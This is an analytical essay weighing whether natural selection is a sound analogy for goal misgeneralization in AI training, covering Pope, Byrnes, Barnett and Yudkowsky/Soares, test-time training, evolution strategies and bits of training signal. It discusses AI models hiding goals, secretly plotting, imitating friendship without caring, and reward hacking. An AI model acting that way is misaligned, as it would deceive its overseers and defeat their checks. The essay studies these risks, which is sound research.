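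Pope adds that the engineers may still have to stop fuel tanks from catching fire in a crash. If they copied lessons from EVO-Inc., they might fit armour between the driver and the wheels, which would not prevent a fuel tank fire. A bad analogy can lead people to guard against the wrong thing, which is a good reason to drop it even when its conclusion is partly right. EVO-Inc. is also a clear case of undercutting, because the discovery of the landmines removes one reason to expect explosions without making the fuel tank any safer.

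Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, objected that Pope's standard would rule out most arguments from history, because we usually understand something about why a past event happened, and its causes never apply exactly to the present. He also argued that if civilization had developed gradually over millions of years, and people consciously tried to maximize their genetic fitness, it would seem crazy not to become more optimistic about AI. He concluded that the history we actually had must be evidence for being less optimistic.

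Pope replied that an analogy depends on whether the causes play the same role in both cases, not on how similar the cases are. Most pairs of facts have no bearing on each other, such as the pattern of dust on his pillow and North Korea's nuclear programme. He considered the alternative history nearly impossible and said it would contradict almost all his ideas about how optimization works.

Mowshowitz is right that if one outcome would have been reassuring, the opposite outcome has to be at least slightly worrying. But the effect can be tiny. Suppose there was a 5% chance of fitness-seeking humans if AI training is safe, and a 1% chance if it isn't. Then the fact that humans don't seek fitness favors unsafe training by a likelihood ratio of only 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04. On the objection about history, Pope's rule applies only to events whose causes we understand well, which excludes most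 historical events. Mowshowitz and Pope mainly disagree about whether Pope has fully explained the human case. Mowshowitz accepted that if there were reasons evolution was bound to produce this result, people should discuss those reasons instead of citing the result. He thinks people cite it because the reasons aren't obvious to most of them.

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* rejects the analogy about as fully as Pope does, but explicitly does not reject the conclusion. Its author partly agrees with the point people use the analogy to make, but thinks they should still avoid bad arguments. The author would rather rely on direct evidence about trained models, even if that evidence is poor. In the illustrative calculation, if the experiments had a ratio of 100 instead of 4, the estimate would be 96% without the analogy and 99% with it. If their ratio were 1/100, the estimate would be 0.2% without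 the analogy and 0.7% with it. Strong direct evidence could point either way, and in both cases it would make the analogy unimportant.

Barnett and colleagues compare natural selection to developers who train an algorithm that then trains a neural network. They argue that such a network's quirks would be hard to predict from the developers' objective, but that this "tells us very little" about a network that developers train directly. This argument only removes the analogy's support for worries about inner misalignment. They go further and conclude that "You do get what you train for" by adding their comparison with human learning and claiming that control over every parameter ties behaviour much more closely to the training data.

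Offering a rival analogy is a legitimate way to argue, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists a clearly superior rival among the things that can defeat an argument from analogy. But the rival has to pass the same tests. The connection within human learning has to be the right one, and AI training must not lack anything that connection depends on. The example of the child and moneylending shows that people often learn what their surroundings consistently teach, but not what a learner will do when two different lessons fit everything it was taught, as in the maze where every door was red. The maze case involved no evolution, and the training acted directly on the agent.

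| | Inference from the differences | Separate evidence offered against the risk |
|---|---|---|
| *The Evolution Argument Sucks* | drop the analogy | none; direct evidence should decide |
| Pope | drop the analogy | examples from machine learning |
| Barnett and colleagues | drop the analogy and use human learning instead | predictable human upbringing, friendly behaviour of current models |

None of the three shows that AI is safe merely by showing that it is unlike evolution.

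### Whether the other arguments came from evolution

The failure of the analogy would weaken the case for inner misalignment more if the other arguments for it depended on the analogy. On the forum LessWrong, one commenter wrote that the arguments for misgeneralization don't depend on it. Another replied with passages from a dozen posts, discussions and interviews involving MIRI researchers, all of which appealed to evolution. He quoted the AI researcher Alex Turner to support the charge that many classic alignment arguments, at least as MIRI makes them, rest on "little more than analogies with evolution".

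If the charge is correct, the earlier calculation counts the same evidence twice. If the theoretical arguments were only the human example in more abstract words, their ratio would fall to 1 along with the analogy's. Only the experiments would be left, and the estimate would drop from 73% to 31% rather than to 47%.

But people can get an idea from an analogy and then support it in another way. In 1934 the pharmacologist Otto Schaumann was testing synthetic compounds for their effect on muscle spasms. One of them, meperidine, made the tails of mice curl into an S, which researchers had seen only with morphine. Schaumann guessed that meperidine might share morphine's other effects. Tests on rats, rabbits, dogs and eventually people showed that it was an effective painkiller. Even if curled tails had nothing to do with pain relief, we would still know that meperidine is a painkiller, because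 those tests did not depend on the mice's tails.

One defender of the evolution analogy says it drew his attention to features of AI training that make misalignment more likely, and that once he had noticed them, he could stop thinking about evolution and think directly about AI. The argument behind the red-door example doesn't depend on the analogy either, because anyone can check it without knowing any biology.

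The charge has more force against claims about how likely or how large the departure from the intended goal will be. Knowing that two goals can earn the same score doesn't tell us which one training will find. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that training tends to find the wrong one, and his argument rests partly on the example of humans. He also writes that capabilities generalize further than alignment, which he presents as an abstract account of what happened to early humans. Anyone whose confidence in the theory came partly from how well it seemed to explain humans should give up that part of their confidence. Reducing the theory's ratio from 2 to 1.5 would lower the final estimate from 47% to 40%.

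The results of experiments on AI models do not depend on biology, though an analogy can influence which experiments people run. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that a misleading analogy can become entrenched if it leads researchers to construct data that fit it. A team that expects misgeneralized goals may design a training environment to produce them. If it succeeds, it has still shown that such goals can occur, but the result may not show how often they occur in ordinary training.

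### The return to a low starting point

A skeptic might reply that without the analogy there was never much reason to consider the hypothesis. Pope makes this argument about the sharp left turn, the claim that AI systems will suddenly become more general at the same moment as all our alignment techniques fail. He asks why anyone should take such a specific claim seriously once the evolution analogy is gone.

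An analogy can make a claim plausible in two senses. Some analogies are meant to make a claim more probable, while others only pick it out from countless possibilities as worth investigating. Darwin used the comparison with animal breeding in the second way. He wrote that it made natural selection probable "in some very slight degree", which was enough for him to test the idea against the facts. If an analogy was the only reason to investigate a claim and the analogy fails, the claim is no more worth investigating than any other bare possibility.

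Pope has a good point about the claim he has in mind, because it requires several things to happen. If there were a 10% chance of a sudden jump in generality, and a 10% chance that every alignment technique would then fail at once, the chance of both would be 1%. Experiments on misgeneralized goals would do little to raise that estimate, because they are not about sudden jumps. Without an analogy or some other argument for the combination, the estimate should stay low.

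The claim that a trained system may have a goal other than the intended one is much broader, because it does not require a sudden jump and many different goals would make it true. The opposite claim, that training will produce the intended goal, is at least as specific. Neither should be assumed by default. The 10% starting point in the illustrative calculation already favours the skeptic, but the theory and experiments still raise it to 47%.

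Barnett and colleagues defend a low starting point with an example. A coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office might be generous or might be plotting to poison everyone, but without specific evidence of a plot, nobody should take the second possibility seriously. Similarly, they argue, AI systems that act friendly might secretly be planning to kill us, but we have no specific evidence that they are.

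We can dismiss the theory that a coworker's cookies are poisoned because offices have seen a huge number of homemade cookies and very few poisonings. That evidence is about humans, so the low probability would not automatically carry over to a new kind of mind. A murder plot is also an extreme alternative to generosity. A coworker might plausibly bring cookies because she wants people to like her or hopes for a promotion. She would bring the same cookies as a generous coworker, but if she wanted a promotion, she might behave differently once she had it. A misgeneralized goal is more like these motives than like a murder plot, since it requires neither malice nor pretence.

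Barnett and colleagues have a stronger argument than a low prior. They point out that millions of people use AI systems every day, often in situations that never came up in training, and rarely if ever catch one plotting to kill everyone. This evidence is like the white swans in Pollock's example, which gave the birdwatcher a reason of her own for her original view. How much it should reassure us depends on how likely a system with a bad goal would be to reveal it while still weak, a question about AI that the failure of the evolution analogy does not help us answer.

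### Trust in the people who make the argument

A bad argument can also damage the reputation of the people who rely on it. Most readers cannot judge every technical claim about AI, so their worry may rest partly on the word of researchers who say the danger is real. If those researchers have promoted a poor argument for years, readers should trust them less. Barnett and colleagues make a broader case for distrust. They say that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee language models or predict that systems this capable would be so easy to make friendly, and that the two have since insisted their theory was always compatible with the new evidence.

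For a reader who relied on those researchers' word, this is a sound reason to lower the estimate. Like Simon's remark about Herbert, it makes the testimony count for less. The testimony would become evidence of safety only if the researchers were wrong so reliably that the opposite of what they say was usually true. Nor does this affect anything a reader can check without trusting them, such as the logic of the red-door example or the behaviour of a model in a published experiment.

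The analogy's failure would be more damaging if its supporters had chosen it as their strongest argument, because it would then be reasonable to infer that their other arguments are worse. But Yudkowsky and Soares chose their examples for a general audience, and a story about sugar and contraception is easier to follow than a discussion of which goals fit the same training data. Hubinger and colleagues, who had doubts about their own comparison with evolution, offered other arguments in the same paper. Readers can examine the other arguments directly to see whether they are weak.

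Skeptics face the same kind of complaint. Mowshowitz noted that Pope often cites parallels between humans and AI systems as grounds for optimism, although it would be easy to list differences there too. Pope answered that brains and AI systems share causes that play similar roles in how each learns, while evolution's two levels of learning mostly prevent such a match. If he is right, he is being consistent, but finding out whether he is right requires comparing how evolution, brains and AI systems learn.

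## Two levels of learning in evolution and one in AI training

Natural selection shapes people's motives only indirectly. It changes which genes are common, the genes build a brain that can learn, and the brain picks up many of its motives from experience. Computer scientists call this bilevel optimization, in which an outer process adjusts an inner process that does its own learning. Pope thinks people ended up indifferent to genetic fitness because evolution works on two levels. He argues that AI training works on only one, so evolution gives us no reason to expect the same result in AI.

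### Genomes, brains and models

Pope makes the comparison in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, a 2023 reply to a podcast interview. He divides every learning system, human or artificial, into three levels:

| Level | What it does | In humans | In AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | sets up the learning process | genome | training code |
| Middle | stores what the system has learned | connectome (the connections between brain cells) | weights (the model's parameters) |
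| Bottom | applies that learning to the current situation | activity of brain cells | activations (temporary values the network computes for each input) |

A genome determines roughly which regions a brain has, how its cells change with experience, and which experiences feel rewarding. From birth, the brain adjusts its connections to predict its surroundings better and get more reward. Pope thinks a person's values form this way, along with skills and beliefs. When the person dies, the connections disappear. Children inherit genes that carry almost no trace of what their parents learned, and natural selection makes one small change to the population's mix of genes before the next generation starts learning from scratch.

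Pope estimates that experience adjusts the human brain about 1.2 billion times per generation, while evolution adjusts the human learning process only once. He uses this gap to explain the sudden growth in human abilities, but it also matters for goals. AI training has no such gap, because each step of gradient descent changes the weights, where a model stores whatever goals it has.

Pope acknowledges that the genome wires a few circuits directly, such as those that regulate the heartbeat or pull a hand away from a hot stove. He adds that it influences an individual's values through the rewards it builds in, although it does not set those values. Critics of his account point out that many animals learn by imitating their parents, so some of what an individual learns can outlast it even in other species. But imitation only passes on what the parents learned, and doesn't give natural selection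 a way to correct an individual's values.

The two levels also explain why people did not end up wanting genetic fitness itself. Early humans had no concept of it, so selection could never favour a reward circuit that made people value it. Pope compares the task to landing a plane at a particular airport when all you control is the shape of the fuselage at takeoff. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* adds that genes may be unable to specify an adult who wants something so abstract regardless of upbringing, even though some possible brains do want it. Selection may therefore have failed because of limits on what genes can encode, which is little evidence about how hard it is to find a network with a given goal. Nobody plans to do the equivalent in AI, which would be trying to set a model's goals by choosing only its architecture and a few training settings.

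Pope names something that the human outcome depended on and argues that AI training lacks it, which is the sort of difference Bartha's test requires.

### Two training runs

People often describe human history as training on the savannah followed by deployment in the modern world. Pope objects that no living person learned anything on the savannah. Someone born in 1990 started learning in 1990, from modern food, media and people. On Pope's account, ancestral and modern humans are separate training runs of similar code on different data.

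Suppose a developer trains one network on French text, then uses the same code to train a second network on Japanese text. The second network writes Japanese, but nobody would conclude that the first had failed to stick to French. Pope explains the modern taste for ice cream in the same way, as something people's brains learn from the rewards in a modern environment.

If Pope is right, we can't use the gap between ancestral and modern behaviour to predict how far a model's behaviour will shift once it leaves training. He expects such predictions to be too pessimistic, because two systems trained on different data usually differ more from each other than one system does between two situations. That removes much of the support for claims about the size of the problem, such as the 2025 book's claim that a mature AI's preferences are almost certain to differ from ours.

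The argument does not affect the more modest claim that a process can select hard for one thing and produce a creature that wants something else. That was already true of people in the ancestral environment. The argument also does not affect the red-door example, where a single agent trains once and then enters a new maze with the same weights.

Part of the comparison also holds at the top level of Pope's table. Selection tuned the human genome in one environment, and the genome now builds learners in another. Similarly, developers work out a training procedure on small models and then use it on a large one. Pope mentions that OpenAI predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computing power, so a procedure can transfer quite predictably. But those predictions were about ability, and a procedure that transfers well for ability could still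 transfer badly for goals.

### What human upbringing shows

Pope prefers to compare AI training with what a brain learns during life. In this comparison, the brain's reward signals correspond to the rewards in training, and a person's values correspond to the model's. Brains and language models both learn mainly by predicting their input and to a lesser extent from reward, and in both, learning changes the network that produces the behaviour. Pope draws the ordinary conclusion that if you reward a learner for doing something, it will tend to do similar things in future. Barnett and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that you get what you train for, citing the example of a child who grows up to condemn moneylending like everyone nearby.

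But people who grow up in similar homes turn out quite differently. In *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL*, Steven Byrnes, who studies how to make brain-like AI safe, agrees with Pope that people acquire their goals largely through reinforcement learning during life. He also accepts the evidence that genes predict adult personality fairly well and that parenting has little lasting effect on it, except in cases of abuse and neglect. He thinks the two are compatible because children are born with different reward systems and their parents control only a small part of the reward they receive.

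For example, a child may enjoy thinking defiant thoughts. The enjoyment comes immediately, it always attaches to the right thought, and Byrnes imagines it happening 3,000 times a day. Praise from a parent might come a few times a day. It sometimes follows bad behaviour the parent missed, and the child may not like it. People also keep learning after childhood. They discover what suits them among friends, at work and in new cities, and much of what they did to please their parents fades.

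The moneylending example looks weaker in this light. A child raised among people who condemn lending at interest will often live among them as an adult too, so the example doesn't show whether the belief would last without the pressure. A better test would be to move that person to a city of bankers. Byrnes points to changes in public opinion, such as the American shift on gay marriage, as evidence that people keep learning from their surroundings as adults.

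Developers may have more influence than parents, because they write the reward function, which puts them closer to the position of the genome. But parents' limited influence still weakens one argument for optimism. In the 2023 essay *AI is easy to control*, Pope and Nora Belrose observed that parents have only crude tools for shaping children, yet most people absorb their culture's values and behave reasonably well. In *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, Byrnes replied that innate drives deserve most of the credit. To him, saying that parents shape children into kind adults sounds almost as absurd as saying that they shape them into adults with four-chambered hearts.

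Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience* summarizes the theory behind this reply. Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which starts out much like an untrained network, and a mostly hardwired steering subsystem, which supplies goals and rewards. He guesses that the part of the steering subsystem responsible for compassion and similar feelings would take hundreds of lines of code, and says nobody knows what they are. AI developers instead train their reward models on the judgments of adults. Byrnes allows that this may work well, but human decency is not evidence that it will, because people did not become decent that way.

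The comparison with a human lifetime raises another difficulty for the slogan that you get what you train for, because people do not simply want what their brains' learning signals measure. Pope himself points out that the brain constantly adjusts itself to predict what it will see next, yet nobody longs to sit in a dark room where every prediction would come true. (He later conceded that he had overstated this a little, since predictability may contribute to some of the brain's rewards.) Many mathematicians would turn down a drug that made them feel they had proved a great theorem, and some prisoners have died under torture to protect a cause.

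Pope thinks that training a network on an objective almost never gives it the goal of maximizing that objective. He finds this reassuring because it means a model trained to predict text will not scheme to make text more predictable. But this leaves open what goal the model will have instead. So human learning supports the slogan only in the weak sense that rewarded behaviour becomes more common. Someone worried about inner misalignment can accept that, since the agent's rewarded behaviour also became more common in the red-door maze.

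Pope and Belrose claim that gradient descent would break up a secret plot, because the parts of the network that carried it could do more to improve the score. Byrnes replies that a person can keep a secret desire for years, through millions of other thoughts, without acting on it. The human case is weak evidence against Pope and Belrose's claim. Byrnes suspects that the brain revises its desires with a cruder method than gradient descent, so a desire that survives in a brain might not survive in a language model. One of his critics also asked why anyone would expect the brain's reward system to remove such a desire.

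### Evolution as the research field

Byrnes draws his own comparison in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with abilities as broad as a person's). He matches the human genome with the program that trains an AI, a lifetime of learning with the training run, and an adult with the finished model. He gives evolution no counterpart because engineers write the program.

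Others argue that evolution does have a counterpart in AI development. AI researchers as a community try many architectures, datasets and reward schemes, keep those that give good results, and build the next generation of models on them. If this process corresponds to evolution and a training run corresponds to a lifetime, AI development also has two levels. People's values differ both from what would maximize their brain's rewards and from what would maximize their genetic fitness. Similarly, a model's goals could differ both from its training objective and from what its makers wanted.

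The main reply to this mapping is that its structure is right but the second gap is smaller than it suggests. Researchers know what they want and can check for it during training, whereas natural selection depended only on which organisms left descendants.

One participant in the debate makes the same comparison with a skilled engineer in place of evolution. The engineer wants to design humans who will spread their genes on the savannah. She gives them a powerful learning algorithm and sensible drives, such as pain when injured and pleasure from sweet food, tests the design there, and leaves it alone for 100,000 years. When she returns, people are reading horoscopes, exploring imaginary worlds on screens and taking drugs to suppress the appetite she gave them. The results would surprise her even though she designed every drive herself and each person learned through a single lifetime of training.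 The example assumes that she never checks on her humans or corrects them, so it applies best to AI systems that people leave to act and invent things on their own for a long time.

Byrnes rejects the evolution analogy for a different reason: he doubts that anyone will build AGI that way. In the analogy as he defines it, an outer search does most of the work of designing an inner algorithm and is no longer needed once that algorithm is running. Trial and error works well for finding something like an image classifier, which is very complicated but takes little compute to run. Learning algorithms rest on fairly simple principles but can take weeks to run on a supercomputer, so people do better to design them by hand. In his view, existing automated searches mostly adjust a few settings in a human design.

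Byrnes says that both automated search and human design involve "very difficult inner alignment problems", and he does not conclude that AI will be safe. He and Pope agree on most of the structural facts, including that the genome corresponds to the training code, but they disagree about the danger.

### The narrow genome and real friendship

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that the difference between genes and weights can even increase worry about AI. The human genome has about 3 billion letters. Each letter is one of four, so it carries 2 bits, and the whole genome would fit into about 750 megabytes. Llama 3.1 405B, a language model that Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters. At 2 bytes each, they take up 810 gigabytes, more than a thousand times as much.

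Our ancestors who looked like good friends were more likely to survive and have children. In principle, genes could have produced people who only pretended to be friends, but a full guide to when betrayal pays off would not fit in a handful of genes. Our ancestors also had to seem honest long before they were clever enough to work out when lying was safe. Genes that made people actually care about their friends were a much simpler solution. Gradient descent can teach a model an enormous number of separate patterns of conversation, so it depends less on that shortcut. Just as a model can learn what drunk people say without getting drunk, it can learn what a friend would say in every situation without becoming anyone's friend.

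Pope had already answered a similar argument that Yudkowsky made in the interview. Pope has no strong expectation about whether evolution or gradient descent would find simpler solutions if both worked directly on the same network, and he notes that gradient descent is already strongly biased toward simple ones. He thinks the comparison is probably invalid anyway, because natural selection selected settings for a learner, while gradient descent shapes the trained network itself.

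The argument also has a problem on its own terms, because nobody can say how much of human kindness we owe to the narrow genome. Yudkowsky and Soares mention that male lions routinely kill other lions' cubs, and lions have narrow genomes too. So a tight limit on genetic information is not enough to produce friendliness, and must have mattered in combination with the particular social life of early humans. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this, and add that even an AI raised in a simulated tribe would probably turn out differently.

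The argument is better at countering optimism than at giving a separate reason for alarm. Take the person in the earlier illustrative calculation, who had dropped the evolution analogy and was left with odds of 8 to 9, or 47%, that AI training will produce a dangerous misgeneralized goal. Suppose this person also found it reassuring that natural selection, a crude process, still produced mostly decent people, and gave that fact a likelihood ratio of 1/2. The odds would fall to 8 to 18, or 31%. If human decency depended on a narrow genome and a tribal life that AI training lacks, the ratio returns to 1 and the estimate to 47%. To raise the estimate above 47%, Yudkowsky and Soares would need to show that gradient descent favours imitation over real concern, and the size of the genome can't settle that claim about AI.

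### Inner loops in current training methods

Pope was writing in 2023, when the leading language models came from a single large training run. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, he listed what a developer would have to do to repeat evolution's sudden jump for the same reasons:

1. Build an inner learner whose own objective makes no mention of human values.
2. Give it billions of times more optimization power than the outer process.
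3. Let it run without supervision or correction from outside.

He thought no sane developer would do this, and that it would be wasteful. One well-known bilevel method used 10 to 40 times more computation on its inner loop than on its outer loop, and later researchers got nearly the same performance after removing most or all of the inner loop.

AI researchers use "outer loop" and "inner loop" in much the way Pope does. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) defines the inner loop as adjusting a model's parameters θ on the examples of one task, and the outer loop as adjusting the learning process's settings ω across many tasks:

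θ*(ω) = the θ with the lowest training loss under settings ω

ω* = the ω for which θ*(ω) has the lowest loss on test data

For evolution, ω is the genome and θ is the brain's connections. Several methods now in use or under study have something like this structure, to varying degrees:

| Method | Outer and inner loop? | What becomes of the inner learning |
|---|---|---|
| Learning within context | loosely | it ends with the conversation |
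| Reinforcement learning over long reasoning | loosely | it ends with the task |
| Notes saved between sessions | usually no outer loop | it persists as text |
| Test-time training with a trained starting point | yes | it changes weights, which are reset for the next input |
| Continual learning | only if something also tunes the learner | it changes weights and persists |
| Evolution strategies | no | there is none |
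| AI agents that tune training | yes | it becomes the finished model |

Even an ordinary language model can learn within its context. If a prompt contains a few examples of an unfamiliar task, the model will often pick up the pattern, although its weights stay the same. Some researchers have found a form of gradient descent operating inside small models as they do this. *Against Yudkowsky’s evolution analogy for AI x-risk [unfinished]* argues that gradient descent should rarely discover optimizers that work in loops. Its author at first thought that one such result refuted this thesis, but stood by it because the result came from a simplified one-layer model trained on very particular problems. In any case, this inner learning is brief, and gradient descent has shaped every weight it relies on.

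Long reasoning comes closer to what Pope described. A model may write many pages of reasoning before it answers, and training may reward only the answer. One reader asked whether this already met his three conditions. Another replied that training can adjust the model in response to the reasoning itself, whereas natural selection never had access to anyone's thoughts. The model also begins each problem with everything it learned before, including a good deal about human values, while a baby's brain learns nearly everything from scratch. Both differences are real, but the first protects developers less when they reward only the final answer, because training then strengthens whatever reasoning led to the rewarded answer, good or bad.

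Saved notes are more like culture than genes. Yudkowsky and Soares compared the language models of 2024 to people with amnesia, who remember their past up to a certain date but not yesterday's conversation. An assistant that writes notes for its later sessions partly overcomes this limitation. What it learns can build up without any change to its weights, so its behaviour can drift after training.

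The clearest examples of two loops come from test-time training, in which a model keeps adjusting its weights while people use it. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model that trains itself on a document as it reads. In the inner loop, the model predicts each next word of the document and takes a gradient step after every 1,000 or so tokens, changing only some of the layers in the last quarter of the network. The outer loop adjusts the model's starting weights so that it predicts well after this learning. In a small experiment, a model with ordinary starting weights gained little from learning as it read, while one whose starting weights the outer loop had trained did almost as well as a standard model that could look back over the whole text.

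This is bilevel optimization in the full sense, and the inner learning is even discarded after each document, since the next one begins from the same starting weights. But a document of 128,000 tokens gives only about 128 inner steps, roughly ten million times fewer than Pope's figure for a human generation. The outer loop also calculates how a small change to the starting weights would have affected every later step, information that natural selection did not have.

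Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Consolidating Reasoning with Test-Time Training*, went further by giving the two loops different objectives. In the inner loop, a small add-on to the model learns to reproduce several attempts at a problem, including wrong ones. The outer loop rewards the add-on for making the model's final solution correct, either by comparison with expert solutions or through reinforcement learning. In one test, a model with 4 billion parameters learned from eight attempts at each problem, all of which had reached wrong answers. It then solved 69.5% of the problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, about as many as it solved by thinking at length on its own.

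In both systems, the inner objective is to predict text and does not refer to human values, so they meet Pope's first condition. They fall far short of the second. They partly meet the third, because once people are using the model, the inner loop runs without the outer one. Byrnes wrote in 2023 that brains change their connections while thinking about a problem, whereas language models do not change their weights. Some language models now do, as these systems show, although the experiments used models with at most 4 billion parameters.

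A model that kept such changes permanently would be a continual learner. That would not recreate evolution's two levels, since a person also learns continually during a single lifetime. But it would weaken Pope's argument about separate training runs. He says that modern humans are no guide to a deployed AI because they are still learning from a new environment, while the AI has finished its training. An AI that kept learning from its users and its work would, like modern humans, be learning from a new environment, and it could develop new preferences there after its developers had finished testing it.

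Evolution strategies, despite the name, do not recreate the two levels. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used one to fine-tune language models with up to 8 billion parameters. They make 30 copies of a model, add random noise to all the parameters of each copy, and score how well each one does. They then shift the original model towards the noise that scored well:

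new θ = old θ + α × average of (score × noise)

Here α sets the step size, and each score is measured relative to the average. On a puzzle that asks for an arithmetic expression equal to a target number, this method raised one model's accuracy from 10% to 60.5%, while the best reinforcement learning method reached 32.5%. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) made the approach more efficient for large models by using a simpler kind of noise. For a table of 4,000 by 4,000 parameters, the simplest version needs 8,000 random numbers instead of 16 million. *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (2026) explains why the simpler noise works nearly as well.

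Like natural selection, these methods try random variations and favour the ones that score well. But the copies learn nothing between their creation and their test, and the search changes the model's own weights. On Pope's account, the second feature is what matters, so he should expect these methods to behave like other AI training. When Qiu and colleagues trained models to give short answers, they found less reward hacking with this kind of search than with reinforcement learning. Reward hacking is a different problem from a misgeneralized goal, but the result shows that a search can work like natural selection without producing more unwanted behaviour.

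The last method in the table supports the idea that the research field corresponds to evolution. Choosing the data, rewards and settings for a training run is an outer loop, and the run itself is the inner one. Byrnes thought automated versions of this outer loop were of minor importance because they only adjusted a few settings. An AI agent that can repeatedly rewrite the training program, run it and check the result is doing the design work that he expected people to keep doing. If the agent judges each version by a test score, it will keep whatever training procedure raises that score, and the process won't check the resulting models' goals unless someone adds a test for them.

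## How much the training signal tells the learner

An animal does thousands of useful and harmful things in its life, but natural selection responds only to how well its genes spread. Gradient descent gets feedback far more often, adjusting billions of parameters after every batch of text. Some skeptics conclude that AI training should remove unwanted motives that natural selection would have left in place. This argument works only if the gap in feedback is large and if more feedback removes unwanted motives.

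### From generations to tokens

Learning the result of a fair coin toss provides 1 bit of information. Learning that an event with probability *p* happened provides −log₂ *p* bits, so rarer events provide more.

Biologists have tried to calculate how many bits natural selection can add to a species' genes in one generation. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, trace the first limits to Motoo Kimura in 1961 and R. P. Worden in 1995. This early work suggested that the gain cannot exceed the cost of selection, which measures how unequally individuals reproduce:

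cost = sum over all genotypes of (share of population × relative fitness × log₂ relative fitness)

Suppose half of a population leaves no offspring and the other half leaves twice the average number. The genes then gain at most ½ × 2 × log₂ 2 = 1 bit, even though each breeding couple has to raise four children to keep the population steady. A gain of 3 bits would require that only one individual in eight breed and that each couple raise 16 children.

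Yudkowsky and Soares have such limits in mind when they write, in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that selection could add only a handful of bits of information per generation to our ancestors' genes. They refer readers to a 1966 book by the biologist George Williams. The figure is disputed, however. According to LessWrong's summary of the debate, Worden's calculation "must either have been wrong, or required some additional assumptions".

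Hledík and colleagues proved a more general limit that is higher by a factor of the population size. The tight early limits apply when selection acts strongly on a single gene, but weak selection on many genes at once can shift thousands of them slightly in each generation. For a sexually reproducing population of 10,000 with a cost of only 0.03, the new limit is 2 × 10,000 × 0.03, or 600 bits per generation. At that rate, a million generations could fill a tenth of the human genome's 750 megabytes. Hledík and colleagues think this is unlikely to have happened, because some selection was probably strong and changing conditions may have undone earlier gains.

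Text prediction provides much more information than even the higher limit. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates how much in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), a paper on reinforcement learning (RL). An untrained model choosing among 50,000 to 100,000 possible tokens gains about 16 bits from seeing the right one. As it gets better at predicting the next token from context, it gains less from each one, about 3 bits for most of training. Ord estimates that GPT-4's training text contained about 10 trillion tokens. At 3 bits each, that makes about 30 trillion bits, or 5,000 times as much as the human genome could hold.

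These figures are upper limits, since a model may not absorb all the information its training provides. Adding parameters does not raise the limits, because the adjustment to every parameter is calculated from the same batch of text. Even a trillion adjustments together cannot contain more information than the batch does.

### One result for a whole attempt

The comparison looks very different in reinforcement learning, where one pass-or-fail result from an automatic check may be the only feedback on thousands of tokens of reasoning. If the model succeeds with probability *p*, the average information in that result is

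H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

A pass-or-fail result provides at most 1 bit of information per attempt on average, when the model succeeds half the time. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, a success provides about 10 bits, but successes are so rare that the average is about 0.011 bits per attempt.

| Feedback on 10,000 tokens | Information available |
|---|---|
| text prediction at 3 bits per token | 30,000 bits |
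| pass or fail, half of attempts succeed | 1 bit |
| pass or fail, 1 attempt in 10 succeeds | 0.47 bits |
| pass or fail, 1 attempt in 1,000 succeeds | 0.011 bits |

Ord assumes that an attempt at a hard reasoning problem is roughly 10,000 tokens long. For software tasks that would take a person an hour or more, he guesses a million. He concludes that the shift to reinforcement learning cuts the information available from an hour of training by a factor of between 1,000 and 1,000,000.

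Reinforcement learning still adjusts every parameter. In a common method, the model makes several attempts at a problem, and the computer compares each reward with the average for the group:

new θ = old θ + η × (reward − average reward) × ∂ ln P/∂θ

Here P is the probability the model gave to the attempt it wrote. If 4 of 16 attempts pass, the average reward is 0.25, so each passing attempt gets a weight of 0.75 and each failing one a weight of −0.25. Everything in a passing attempt becomes more likely, including any mistaken steps. If all 16 attempts fail, every weight is zero and learning stalls, a problem that *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) tries to fix.

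The totals are small. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* describes a run with about 10,000 mathematics problems and 32 attempts at each, which gave the model at most 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. The Chinese company DeepSeek used 5.3 million attempts to train its reasoning model R1-Zero. That comes to at most 5.3 million bits, less than a thousandth of what the human genome could hold. Under the higher limit of 600 bits per generation, natural selection could gather that much in about 9,000 generations.

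According to Ord, AI developers improved their models until 2023 mainly by scaling up text prediction, also called pretraining, and have since put much of their effort into reinforcement learning. *Introducing Composer 1.5* reports that Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, scaled up reinforcement learning twentyfold on the same pretrained model, and ended up using more computing power after pretraining than in pretraining itself. Such a model still gets nearly all its bits from text. But its behaviour as an agent, which matters most for worries about its goals, may depend largely on the few bits that came later.

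### Why a few bits can do so much

A small amount of information can greatly change a trained model. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) froze a model with 7.6 billion parameters and trained only 13 added numbers, which take up 26 bytes. With pass-or-fail rewards, accuracy on a set of mathematics word problems rose from 76% to 91%. When they instead trained the 13 numbers to imitate written solutions, with feedback on every token, accuracy reached only 83%.

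Morris and colleagues explain the difference in terms of signal and noise. Across many attempts, features that affect the reward are consistently correlated with it, while the effects of irrelevant features cancel out. A written solution doesn't mark which of its parts matter, so a model trained to imitate it has to learn the incidental wording along with the method. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) makes a similar argument. Training a model to imitate its own successful attempts gives it feedback on every token, yet this works less well than rewarding it for success. Most of the extra bits are about predicting text and have little to do with succeeding.

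So the number of bits in the training signal is a poor guide to how well training will shape a particular trait. This weakens the skeptic's calculation, but it gives the pessimist little support, because if a model has already learned the concept of helpfulness in pretraining, a few bits of relevant signal might be enough to make it helpful.

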